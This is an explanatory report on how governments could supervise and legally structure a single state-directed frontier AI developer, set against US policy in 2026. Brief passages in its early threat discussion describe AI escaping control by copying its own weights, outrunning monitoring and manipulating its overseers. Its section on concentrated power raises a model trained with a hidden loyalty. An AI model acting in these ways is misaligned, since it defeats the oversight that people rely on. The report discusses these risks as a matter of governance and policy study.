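# How governments supervise a single state-directed developer of high-stakes AI

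## What a single state-directed AI developer is and why it is hard to supervise

A single state-directed AI developer is the one organisation that a government relies on to build its most capable artificial intelligence. The government sets the developer's goals and budget and makes its main decisions, including what gets built. The government has no alternative developer, because it has absorbed or barred the rivals or because they have fallen far behind. The developer may be a public laboratory, a state-owned site run by a contractor, or a private company under an exclusive contract, but ownership matters less than the government's control and the lack of an alternative.

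A single state-directed AI developer is still mostly hypothetical. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the US government might run one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether it should, and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is. The idea has official backers. She cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 urged a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. A government that concentrated AI development in one project would have to supervise that project.

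Some neighbouring arrangements fall outside the definition:

- A defence ministry buys models from three competing companies. It directs each contract, but it can also switch.
- A company outruns every rival on its own money and picks its own goals. The state faces a monopolist, though not one that it directs.
- A government owns shares in several AI companies at once. It has influence over all of them and depends on none in particular.
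- A public body supplies computing power, electricity and data. Kim, in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, reports that advocates want greater public control of this kind, citing the Tennessee Valley Authority, the power corporation that Congress set up in the 1930s. Such a body would count only if it also built the country's most capable models.

The definition also covers a case in which no company changes hands. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the US government might use emergency procurement powers to take up so much computing capacity that nobody outside its own project could train a leading model, though lawyers dispute whether the powers allow this. A favoured developer whose rivals trail by a year or so is harder to classify. A workable test is whether the government could give next year's work to another developer and get something comparable. If it couldn't, it has a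 single developer in practice, whatever the contract is called.

### Why the danger begins before release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. To train one, developers run software on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model does well at its tasks. The weights form a very large file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Once the weights exist, the developer's staff can use the model to write code, run experiments or build the next model. This is called internal deployment, and it can continue for a long time before the model is released, or even if it never is.

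A frontier model may be safety-critical (able to cause deaths or comparable large-scale harm if it fails or if somebody misuses it) before it is released, whereas an airliner cannot crash while it is still a design. Hastings-Woodhouse describes three ways this could happen. A thief could copy the weights of a model in internal use; she cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from doing this. The developer's own people could misuse the model. Or people could lose control of it, possibly before training ends, if the model copied its weights to outside hardware, sped up AI research beyond what anyone could monitor, or manipulated the staff overseeing it.

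Theft and misuse require no new science, but loss of control is more speculative, and her argument for it is about future systems. All three could happen before any customer receives the model, so a supervisor whose powers begin at release would have no authority over them.

It is also hard to know when to inspect an AI developer. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a model's new capabilities can surprise the people who build it, that the link between training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) and performance is poorly understood, and that progress may come in jumps. An annual inspection, which suits a bridge, could easily take place just before a jump and miss the new capabilities.

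### What changes when there is only one

Any frontier developer is hard to supervise, and relying on a single one makes it harder, partly because officials lose the chance to compare developers. Officials who deal with several companies can compare their prices, results and safety practices. In 2025, for example, Hastings-Woodhouse compared how much a model had to grow before each company's policy required new safety tests, measuring growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. OpenAI's threshold was a doubling, Anthropic's a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. None of these thresholds is obviously right, but an official who has all three can ask Google DeepMind why it waits so long. An official who had only one company's threshold would have no obvious question to ask. Foreign rivals offer some comparison, though they are unlikely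 to share their costs. Officials can also compare the developer with its own past performance, but that doesn't show how well another developer would have done.

The government also knows less about the model than the developer does. Hastings-Woodhouse stresses that the technical staff who work with a model will learn of a danger first. The news then has to pass through the project's leadership to reach the government, and somebody at each step may have a reason to soften it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that today's private companies run so much of their own testing that the developer can end up as both the creator and the main assessor of its technology. Concentrating development in one project probably makes this worse, because most of the people who could check the work would work for the developer. With several companies, a government can at least hire people from one to examine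 another.

Secrecy explains only part of what a supervisor does not know. If an AI system's capabilities surprise its developer, the developer will sometimes be unable to answer a reasonable question. A supervisor therefore has to work out whether the developer is withholding an answer or does not have one. Disclosure rules and whistleblower protections help if it is withholding the answer, but only more testing or a slower pace helps if it does not know.

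Economists call a market with one buyer and one seller a bilateral monopoly. If a piece of work costs the developer $3 billion and is worth $9 billion to the state, any price between those figures leaves both sides better off than no deal. Cost and value alone do not determine where in that range the price will land. If a rival would do comparable work for $4 billion, the state need not pay much more than that, so the range shrinks to roughly $3 billion to $4 billion.

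The price within that wider range depends largely on how well each side could withstand a breakdown in negotiations, and neither could withstand one well. The state has years of spending, trained staff and the model weights tied up in one organisation, and the developer has no other customer to which it may sell. Either side can threaten to leave, but neither threat is very believable. The information gap further weakens the state's position, because only the developer has a good idea of *c*, the lower end of the range.

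The model does not predict that the developer wins. Unlike ordinary buyers, governments can pass laws and replace managers. But although the developer cannot leave, its employees can, and a government that pushes too hard may lose the engineers.

The remaining difficulty is that the state is the developer's customer, promoter and regulator at once, and sometimes its owner. As a customer it wants delivery on time, as a promoter it wants a success to announce, and as an owner it wants the asset to gain value, but as a regulator it must be willing to frustrate all three aims. These roles have already begun to mix in the United States, which still has several competing developers. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) describes a single week in June in which President Donald Trump set up a review of new models, signed a directive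 to give the military advanced AI, and said that his team would "look into" a public stake in AI companies.

Single agencies also mix enforcement with promotion. The Department of Justice announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Under its founding memorandum, the task force both coordinates criminal and civil enforcement and advises on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The government's treatment of the chipmaker Nvidia is a starker example. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate the chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November, the same month his Commerce Department was tightening the rules on China's access to restricted chips. Nvidia's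 competitors can complain about favouritism, but a single developer would have no competitors to do so.

### A request for another $5 billion

Suppose a country's single state-directed AI developer asks its ministry for another $5 billion of computing power. Its engineers report that small experiments suggest a larger training run will produce the model the armed forces are waiting for. One official has to recommend whether to approve the request.

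The supervisor can check part of the developer's price, because the market prices of chips and electricity indicate what a unit of computing should cost. But she cannot check how much computing the work requires. No other organisation in the country trains AI at this scale, so she has no competing bid or similar training run for comparison.

So she asks why the run needs this much. The answer rests on experiments that the developer designed, carried out and interpreted. If $3.5 billion would be enough and managers added the rest as a cushion against failed runs, the padded request would look the same to her as an accurate one. The engineers could also be sincerely wrong, because no one can predict performance from compute precisely.

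She could refuse, but then the work would stall, the money already spent would yield nothing for now, and she would have no other supplier to turn to. The developer would be stuck too, because it cannot take the project to another buyer. They would probably compromise, perhaps at $4 billion, and that figure would depend more on how long each side was willing to hold out than on what the run requires.

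Her ministry's other roles make it harder still for her to refuse. The ministry approves the safety of training runs, but it also promised the model to the generals, praised the programme in public, and may own part of the developer. If she turns the request down on safety grounds, she embarrasses the ministry in each of those other roles.

A budget office could easily miss that the larger run might also produce capabilities nobody predicted. If the ministry treats the $5 billion as a spending question and leaves safety for later, it will have funded the run before anyone has assessed that risk.

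### How things stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States has no known developer of this kind. Several private companies compete, and the government is working more closely with them on a voluntary basis. The administration has been fairly explicit about preferring partnership. In a June national security memorandum, it called for deeper ties with AI companies and told agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). American news coverage is a poor guide to China or Europe, where a government could have gone further towards a single state-directed developer with less publicity.

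The main instrument of review is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June and which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which are selected organisations that get early access. The period ends when those partners get the model, not at the public launch, though press accounts often shorten it to 30 days before release.

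All of it is voluntary, and under section 3(c) the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Supervision is also limited because the designation depends on cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would fall outside it. Developers may submit models still under development to find out whether they qualify, but the access period depends on a planned release, so a company could use a covered model internally for months without triggering it.

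According to Buntz, Trump was due on 21 May to sign an earlier draft of the order, nearly identical but with a longer review of 90 days. He cancelled hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks phoned to argue that it would slow American laboratories in their competition with China. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build frontier models. If companies with competitors can get their own review shortened, a sole supplier should find it at least as easy.

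On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows an order of the same day, which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In the wording that The Western Journal reprinted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company commits itself to four layers of control:

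- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including any unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord thus reaches back into training, which the June order barely does. Its weakness is enforcement. It creates no new legal duty, and Business Standard notes that it provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method. The signatories did accept dates when they met officials on 3 December, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will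 put controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it will aim to have held a first meeting of its board committee. (CNA lists SpaceX where the September text had xAI.)

Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, says its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead. The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and its published role doesn't include building AI. According to Hindustan Times's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the 120 days began with Clayton's appointment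 on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

The initiative's reported charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Even this much disclosure, which bears directly on the information gap, is still only a question for study. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacks a durable strategy backed by authority from Congress.

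Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is redrafting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to widen incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help to build their successors. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. These plans assume many developers under common rules. Commentators such as Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, instead call for something closer to state direction.

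## Deciding whether to concentrate development in one organisation

The best-known argument for a single American developer comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He calls some form of this project inevitable, but he doesn't think the state has to own the laboratories. He expects them to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and to work with the Department of Defense roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

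In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson dispute that a merger of Western AGI projects is inevitable. Their research note is rough but is still the most careful treatment of the question. They accept that if a merger is coming anyway, leaving a government to decide only its timing and design, it is better to start early on a good version.

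One argument that development will inevitably concentrate in one organisation is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a second developer can survive as long as total revenue is more than double the cost of training. Suppose training costs $100 billion and the resulting AI earns $250 billion. Two developers who split the revenue would take $125 billion each and cover their costs, though three would not. This example is a little optimistic, because competition between two sellers would also lower prices and reduce total revenue. Still, antitrust law discourages consolidation, and high costs tend to reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one.

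Another argument is that the leading developer could hand its research over to AI and get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Hadshar and Davidson propose preventing this with outside oversight, cheap public access to nearly the best models, and a requirement that the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its effective compute. Nobody has tried this on a frontier developer, and selling weights creates more places they could be stolen from.

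The last argument is that national security will draw the government in. The US government has already become involved, but without merging developers. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, and the company withdrew them for everyone because it could not sort users by nationality. The administration is also moving to take a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, according to the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, calls such measures nationalisation already under way. But they leave several competing developers in place, so a government that wants control must still decide whether to concentrate development in one organisation.

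### The case for one developer

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is reason enough. In his view, no private company can withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Protecting against it would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure government facilities, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical defence of the data centres.

Most of the evidence comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). The Harris brothers, who run Gladstone AI, interviewed over 100 specialists in a year and toured a data centre with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months, which would idle a facility worth about $2 billion. The brothers also write that China has almost certainly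 penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Outsiders can't check that claim because it rests heavily on unnamed insiders and redacted passages, but there is little dispute that the laboratories are vulnerable.

The other arguments for concentration are that it would allow more caution and more speed. Competing companies may skimp on safety for fear of losing the race, whereas a merged developer has no domestic rival. It can also put every available chip and the best scientists into one effort, and apply one set of safety thresholds so that no competitor gains by choosing a laxer one. Aschenbrenner adds that regulation would be too slow. He imagines a year in which officials must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, based on ambiguous test results and alarming intelligence reports, and he compares this situation to fighting a war.

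### Does a merger end the race?

A developer that wants to stay ahead can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose three American companies are two months apart, and the best Chinese developer is nine months behind the leader. The leading company can spend two months on safety work before a domestic rival overtakes it. If all three merged, the new developer could spend nine months on it.

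But if the government made all three companies stop at the same point, they could also spend nine. So this benefit of merging depends on how likely such a rule is to hold. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could feasibly curb the worst effects of domestic racing, though they list this among the places where they might be wrong. The American record in 2026 isn't encouraging, since both the June order and the September Accord rely on voluntary cooperation. But a government too weak to make three companies pause might also struggle to make its own developer pause.

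Teams within one organisation can race each other too, but that is probably a milder problem because a director can order both to stop. The merger would also remove some useful competition. Rival companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging would reduce domestic racing, but maybe not by much.

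The effect on competition with China is harder to judge. In the example above, suppose that pooling resources adds three months to the American lead, but China responds by merging its own developers and gains five months. The lead falls from nine months to seven, and the merged American developer has less time for safety than a common rule would have given the three companies. If the American government justified the merger by the need to beat China, its leaders would also find it politically harder to use whatever lead they had for a pause.

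The decision depends heavily on how strongly China would respond, and the sources disagree about this. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, warn that a race of giant projects would favour China, which plans 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and adds five times as much generating capacity a year as the United States. They acknowledge that export controls still give America a clear advantage in computing power. Harris and Harris agree that an American project would prompt China to accelerate its own work and to sabotage the American project, and their interviewees all agreed that the project's energy use would make it impossible to hide. But Harris and Harris doubt that China could push much harder than it already does, citing a commitment of one trillion yuan to AI infrastructure.

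If they are right, merging would provoke few reactions that wouldn't happen anyway. Whether they are right is a question for intelligence agencies, and published sources can't settle it. Either way, the foreign rival would clearly remain. The day after Washington restricted Anthropic's models, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a model that anybody could download. Lawfare presents the release as the market's response to the restriction, although Z.ai must have begun the work well before the order.

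### Is one site harder to rob than three?

Suppose each of three companies has a 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. A single developer with government protection might cut its risk to 10 percent, which looks like a large improvement.

Most of that improvement doesn't require a merger. If the government brought all three companies up to the same standard, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. The single developer's risk would be lower, at 10 percent, but thieves would probably try harder to steal from it because it would hold the best model in the country. If that raised its risk to 27 percent, it would be no safer than the three companies.

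These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Real thefts aren't independent, because one flaw in shared software could expose all three companies. Hadshar and Davidson add that some vulnerability grows with an organisation's total size, because more staff and buildings give intruders more ways in. They think a single project is more likely to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the resources to respond with a bigger effort.

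Three companies are more exposed to theft than a single well-protected site, but less exposed to sabotage. A thief needs to breach only one company, while a saboteur who wants to halt American development has to stop all three. If each company has an independent 20 percent chance of a crippling attack, the chance of losing all three is under 1 percent, compared with a 10 percent chance of losing the single site. One developer could use several sites, but specialists told Harris and Harris that the communication links between distant campuses would be too vulnerable for them to work as a single cluster. A developer whose secure site is out of action must either stop work or continue somewhere less secure, where the weights are easier to steal.

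So the security evidence is a strong argument for government protection but a weaker one for merging developers. Harris and Harris more or less concede this, since many of their recommendations, including hardened data centres and a domestic supply of components, apply with or without a national project.

### Pooled computing power and common thresholds

Combining three equal companies would triple the computing power available for one training run. If each company's computing power were doubling every year anyway, tripling it would be a substantial but one-time gain, worth about 19 months of growth.

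The merged developer might then waste some of it. Hadshar and Davidson expect more bureaucracy and less innovation. Adam Thierer argues more broadly in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that markets discover which technical ideas work, and he notes that the public hadn't heard of some of today's leading AI companies a few years ago. Chessen and Martell want public money to support several technical approaches, in case China succeeds with one that American companies have neglected.

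Supporters of a project share some of these doubts. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists who spoke to Harris and Harris, including some inside government, didn't think the government would run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government's role to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI, and the chain of command. They also doubt that the government could pay for everything. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 percent of federal discretionary spending.

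Common safety thresholds don't require a single developer either, since a law could impose one minimum on every developer and companies could still exceed it. If the threshold is wrong, a single developer applies the mistake to everything the country builds, while several developers may expose it. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model.

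Of the arguments for a merger that don't depend on secret evidence, I think Aschenbrenner's complaint about speed is the best. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, agrees that ordinary rule-making couldn't keep up with very fast progress. He proposes putting government representatives inside the companies, or creating a board to monitor the companies continuously. This could work with several developers, but each would need its own team of officials who understand the technology, and there may not be enough such people.

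### Concentrated power

A country with one developer has fewer people outside it who could detect or resist an abuse of its technology. Hadshar and Davidson describe how this could lead to a coup. The developer would have no competitor with similar systems and no commercial pressure to sell its best model, so its leaders could keep the most advanced capabilities to themselves. Someone could train a model with a secret loyalty to one person or faction, and few independent experts would be able to find it. A president can also work more closely with one organisation than with five, so the developer and the government, which might have checked each other's power, would start to merge.

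A government could write limits into the developer's charter, but policy can change. A company facing competition has to sell its products to survive, whereas a single developer shares access only because policy requires it. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the developer from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no convincing answer.

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He thinks private chief executives are more likely to seize power, and that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for centuries. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, which nobody keeps safe by giving several companies their own arsenals.

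The analogy fails at an important point. An officer's refusal matters because a government needs officers to carry out its orders, but Aschenbrenner himself notes that a chief executive plotting a coup wouldn't need employees to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president or an agency head. Harris and Harris, who are broadly sympathetic to a project, warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

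Thierer describes a slower kind of failure, quoting the economist Alfred Kahn's argument that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to identify the public interest with that of the companies it depends on. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares, and concluded that only abolishing it would end the airlines' influence over it. Thierer also reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. These cases are weak evidence against strict safety controls, because neither involves a technology that could kill large numbers of people. They are better evidence that officials will use control over a company for purposes other than safety.

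### How the arguments add up

Hadshar and Davidson's firmest conclusion is that it is very unclear whether one project would be better than several. Their best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain about this.

The case for a merger depends heavily on how likely one thinks people are to lose control of AI. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a quarter but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship by three percentage points. For someone who puts the chance of losing control at 8 percent, the merger cuts it by only two points, so it is worthwhile only if losing control is at least one and a half times as bad as dictatorship. If the chance is 40 percent, the merger cuts it by ten points, with the same three-point rise in the risk of dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned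 AI below 10 percent, and say that many others put it higher.

They also name findings that would change their minds: that the government can secure one developer but not several, that regulation can't restrain domestic racing, that China would accelerate less than America, or that someone has designed a single project with robust checks. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between one project and several. I find this persuasive but less comforting than it sounds, because either arrangement needs a competent government to work well.

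### Alternatives to a national developer

The obvious alternative, and the one closest to present practice, is to have several regulated companies develop AI. Chessen and Martell would add a public programme modelled on the Apollo Moon landings, with open research, civilian uses and investment in energy and safety. They estimate that spending the same share of the economy as Apollo did would cost about $100 billion a year today. Their case assumes that AGI will be a general-purpose technology whose benefits come from wide use. The case is much weaker if the first country to build AGI gains a decisive military advantage.

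Bostrom proposes that one or more companies build AGI while people and governments around the world buy their shares. In one illustration, any single foreign country could own up to 20 percent. The host government could still regulate a company or halt its work, but would give up, as far as possible, the power to confiscate it. Rival states with a share of the profits might have less reason to race or to sabotage the work.

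Bostrom is neutral between one company and several. In his single-company version, a government suppresses the competition, which comes close to the arrangement this report examines. But the promises that reassure investors, such as data centres abroad and even foreign-held switches that could disable American data centres, also weaken the state's control over the developer, which makes supervision harder.

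An international developer would aim to keep the advantages of a monopoly without giving one country control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes one modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite network. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Deploying a model or choosing the company to build it would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, which include Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. Members would also ban training above 10²⁷ computing operations outside the project unless the project approved it. The author thinks the plan is tentatively desirable but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and has grown more hesitant since writing it. Persuading the United States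 to share control would be at least as hard as designing the voting rules.

Public ownership is instead about who should control and profit from AI. Spencer Ackerman argues in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* that if AI is as vital to national security as its owners claim, a handful of billionaires shouldn't hold it. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he adds that the owners should receive no compensation. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. He admits its limits: in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, and a year later Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse.

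A government can own part of several AI companies without merging them into a single developer. According to the Cato Institute (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take a half stake in each of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock, and use voting shares and board seats to influence them. The companies could still race each other under partial public ownership. Ackerman's argument about democratic control is a good one, but it doesn't show that a merger would make AI safer.

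### What to check before choosing one developer

A government can merge companies later, but it would struggle to recreate rivals after their staff and equipment had gone. Waiting has a cost too, since secure data centres take years to build. It can reduce that cost by starting on security now, while leaving the companies separate. Before going further, it should be able to establish the following:

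- **Regulation falls short.** Officials have compared the merger with binding rules for several companies, including government-grade security, and can name the benefit that only a merger would bring.
- **The lead survives China's response.** Intelligence agencies have estimated the lead with and without a merger, allowing for faster Chinese development, theft and sabotage.
- **The site is ready.** Hostile testers have tried to rob and disable it before the weights arrive, and the developer has an equally secure place to continue if the site fails.
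- **Leaders would use the extra time.** They have said in advance what evidence would make them pause, even with China close behind.
- **The checks on power already exist.** The people they restrain cannot remove them, and the project does not begin on a promise to add them later.
- **Outsiders can still judge the work.** Enough experts remain outside the developer, with access to its models, to notice a hidden loyalty or a badly chosen safety threshold.
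- **The decision is reversible.** The government has kept the staff, computing power and legal rights it would need to start a second developer, and has worked out how long that would take.

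## Choosing the legal form and the route to control

A government that has decided to rely on one developer still has to choose what kind of organisation the developer will be and find the legal power to create it. Of the five main options, four already exist in other industries. Forethought has proposed the fifth, an AI consortium modelled on Intelsat, but no group of states has tried it.

| Form | Who owns the weights and computing sites | Who hires and pays staff | Who bears losses | What the state can order | How the state can leave |
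| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department or agency | The state | The state, usually on civil service pay | Taxpayers | Any lawful task | Close or reorganise it, often with the legislature's consent |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | The state, if the contract covers the weights | The contractor hires; the state reimburses the pay | Mostly taxpayers | Goals, budgets, and safety and security rules | Replace the contractor and keep the site |
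| Private firm under exclusive contract | The firm or its landlords, unless the contract transfers them | The firm | Depends on the contract | What the contract and general law allow | End the contract, perhaps losing the model |
| Firm with a state shareholding or veto | The firm or its landlords | The firm | All shareholders, including the state | Nothing directly; it can vote, or block listed decisions | Sell the shares or give up the veto |
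| Consortium of states | The consortium, its members or its contractor | The consortium or its contractor | Member states, in agreed shares | What the voting rules allow | Withdraw on the treaty's terms |

### How the five forms work in practice

A department or agency gives ministers the shortest chain of command. If they want to stop a training run, they tell the director, and if the director refuses, they replace the director. Pay is the main difficulty. The pay scale that covers most professional staff in the US government stops a little under $200,000 a year, and leading AI researchers can earn many times that elsewhere. A legislature can exempt an agency from the scale, though other departments will probably ask for the same exemption.

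A government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory avoids part of this problem, because a university or company hires the staff on its own terms and the state reimburses the cost. The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories and uses contractors to run 16 of them. The department can replace a contractor without losing the laboratory. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, new contractors took over in 2006 and 2018 and most of the workforce stayed. But replacing the contractor doesn't create a second developer, and if the staff have misjudged how safe a model is, the change won't correct their mistake.

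An exclusive contract is the quickest form to set up, since the companies already exist. It is also the form most likely to leave the state with less than it thought it was buying. If a firm supplies a model as a service and keeps the weights, the state loses the model when the contract ends. To avoid this, the state needs a copy of the weights, the right to run and alter them, and somewhere to run them. Many developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, so a promise from the developer may not bind whoever owns the chips. Kalash suggests requiring firms that receive public support to keep critical public services going and to deposit safety documents or essential model infrastructure with a third party.

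Shares give the state votes and a claim on the profits, but no right to give orders. Even a majority owner normally works through a board, whose members owe duties to the company and its other shareholders. A golden share lets the state veto certain decisions, such as a sale or a move abroad, but doesn't let it make the firm start anything.

Kalash would make the state an even weaker shareholder. A separate public fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, so that the ministry regulating the company had no financial reason to be lenient. This is a sensible way to share the profits of AI, but the shares would give the state almost no control, so it would need a contract or a statute to direct the company's work.

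A consortium makes it harder for a single government to misuse the developer or to correct it, because that government may need other members' votes. A founder that left Forethought's version would take its part of the encrypted weights with it, but presumably couldn't run that part without the rest.

The legal forms differ most when the state and the developer are in conflict. Suppose officials learn that the developer's leaders have hidden a serious test failure. If the developer is an agency, a minister could replace its head within days. At a contractor-operated laboratory, officials could order the work to stop, although finding another contractor might take a year or more. With a private firm under contract, they could stop paying and keep using the last model delivered, but could enter the building only if the contract or a law let them. A state that held shares in the developer would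 have to call a board meeting, and a state that belonged to a consortium would have to call a vote. For safety-critical work, this favours an agency or a contractor-operated laboratory.

### Legal routes in the United States

The US government owns laboratories, but private companies own the country's most capable models. To direct the development of those models, the government would have to use a new statute, a purchase, a compulsory acquisition, or its existing emergency powers.

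A new statute is the most secure route. Congress can create an agency, fund it, set its pay and forbid anyone else to train models above a given size. It did something similar for nuclear weapons in 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act gave a civilian commission ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it. The law that creates the developer could also include checks on it. But a majority has to agree. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, 2026) treats this as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate plan.

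Buying a developer from willing owners would also require Congress to appropriate the money. Under federal law, an agency can acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorises it. A minority stake can be easier to acquire. In 2025 the administration took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, using money already set aside for the company under chip-manufacturing programmes. But few AI developers are owed public money on that scale.

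Compulsory acquisition requires authority from Congress but not the owners' consent. The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation", which courts usually set at market value, so Ackerman's proposal to confiscate AI companies without payment would conflict with it. Copying the weights and leaving the company alone might also require compensation, because the Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can count as property. Compensation for a company worth $500 billion would equal five years of spending on the Apollo-sized programme that Chessen and Martell priced at $100 billion a year. The researchers could still resign the next day, because the government can condemn only property.

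### The Defense Production Act and the steel seizure case

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is tempting because a president can use it without a new vote. Most of its powers have an expiry date, though, so Congress has to keep renewing them. While they are in force, the Act plainly allows a president to:

- make companies accept orders that national defence requires, and fill them before other customers' orders;
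- expand production with loans, grants and promises to buy;
- collect information about industrial capacity;
- approve agreements between competitors, which then have a defence against antitrust claims.

If computing power ran short, the Pentagon could use the Defense Production Act to have its own work done first. It couldn't use the Act to take over the company or own its model weights, because the power to requisition property lapsed in 1953.

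It is less clear whether an order can change the product or its terms of sale. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the supplier doesn't supply the item, or if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". An AI company could argue that its limits on use are established terms, and that a model without safeguards is something it doesn't supply. The government could reply that a company shouldn't be able to escape the Act by writing a clause into its standard contract. The government's case is stronger if it only wants the existing model without the clause than if the company would have to train a new one.

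Another dispute is over whether the government can use the Act to demand information from developers. The Cairo Review reports that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results and large computing clusters. Critics doubted that a power to survey industry covered such requirements. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on the question.

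The limit on a president acting without Congress comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel during the Korean War, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over the mills and keep them running. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power.

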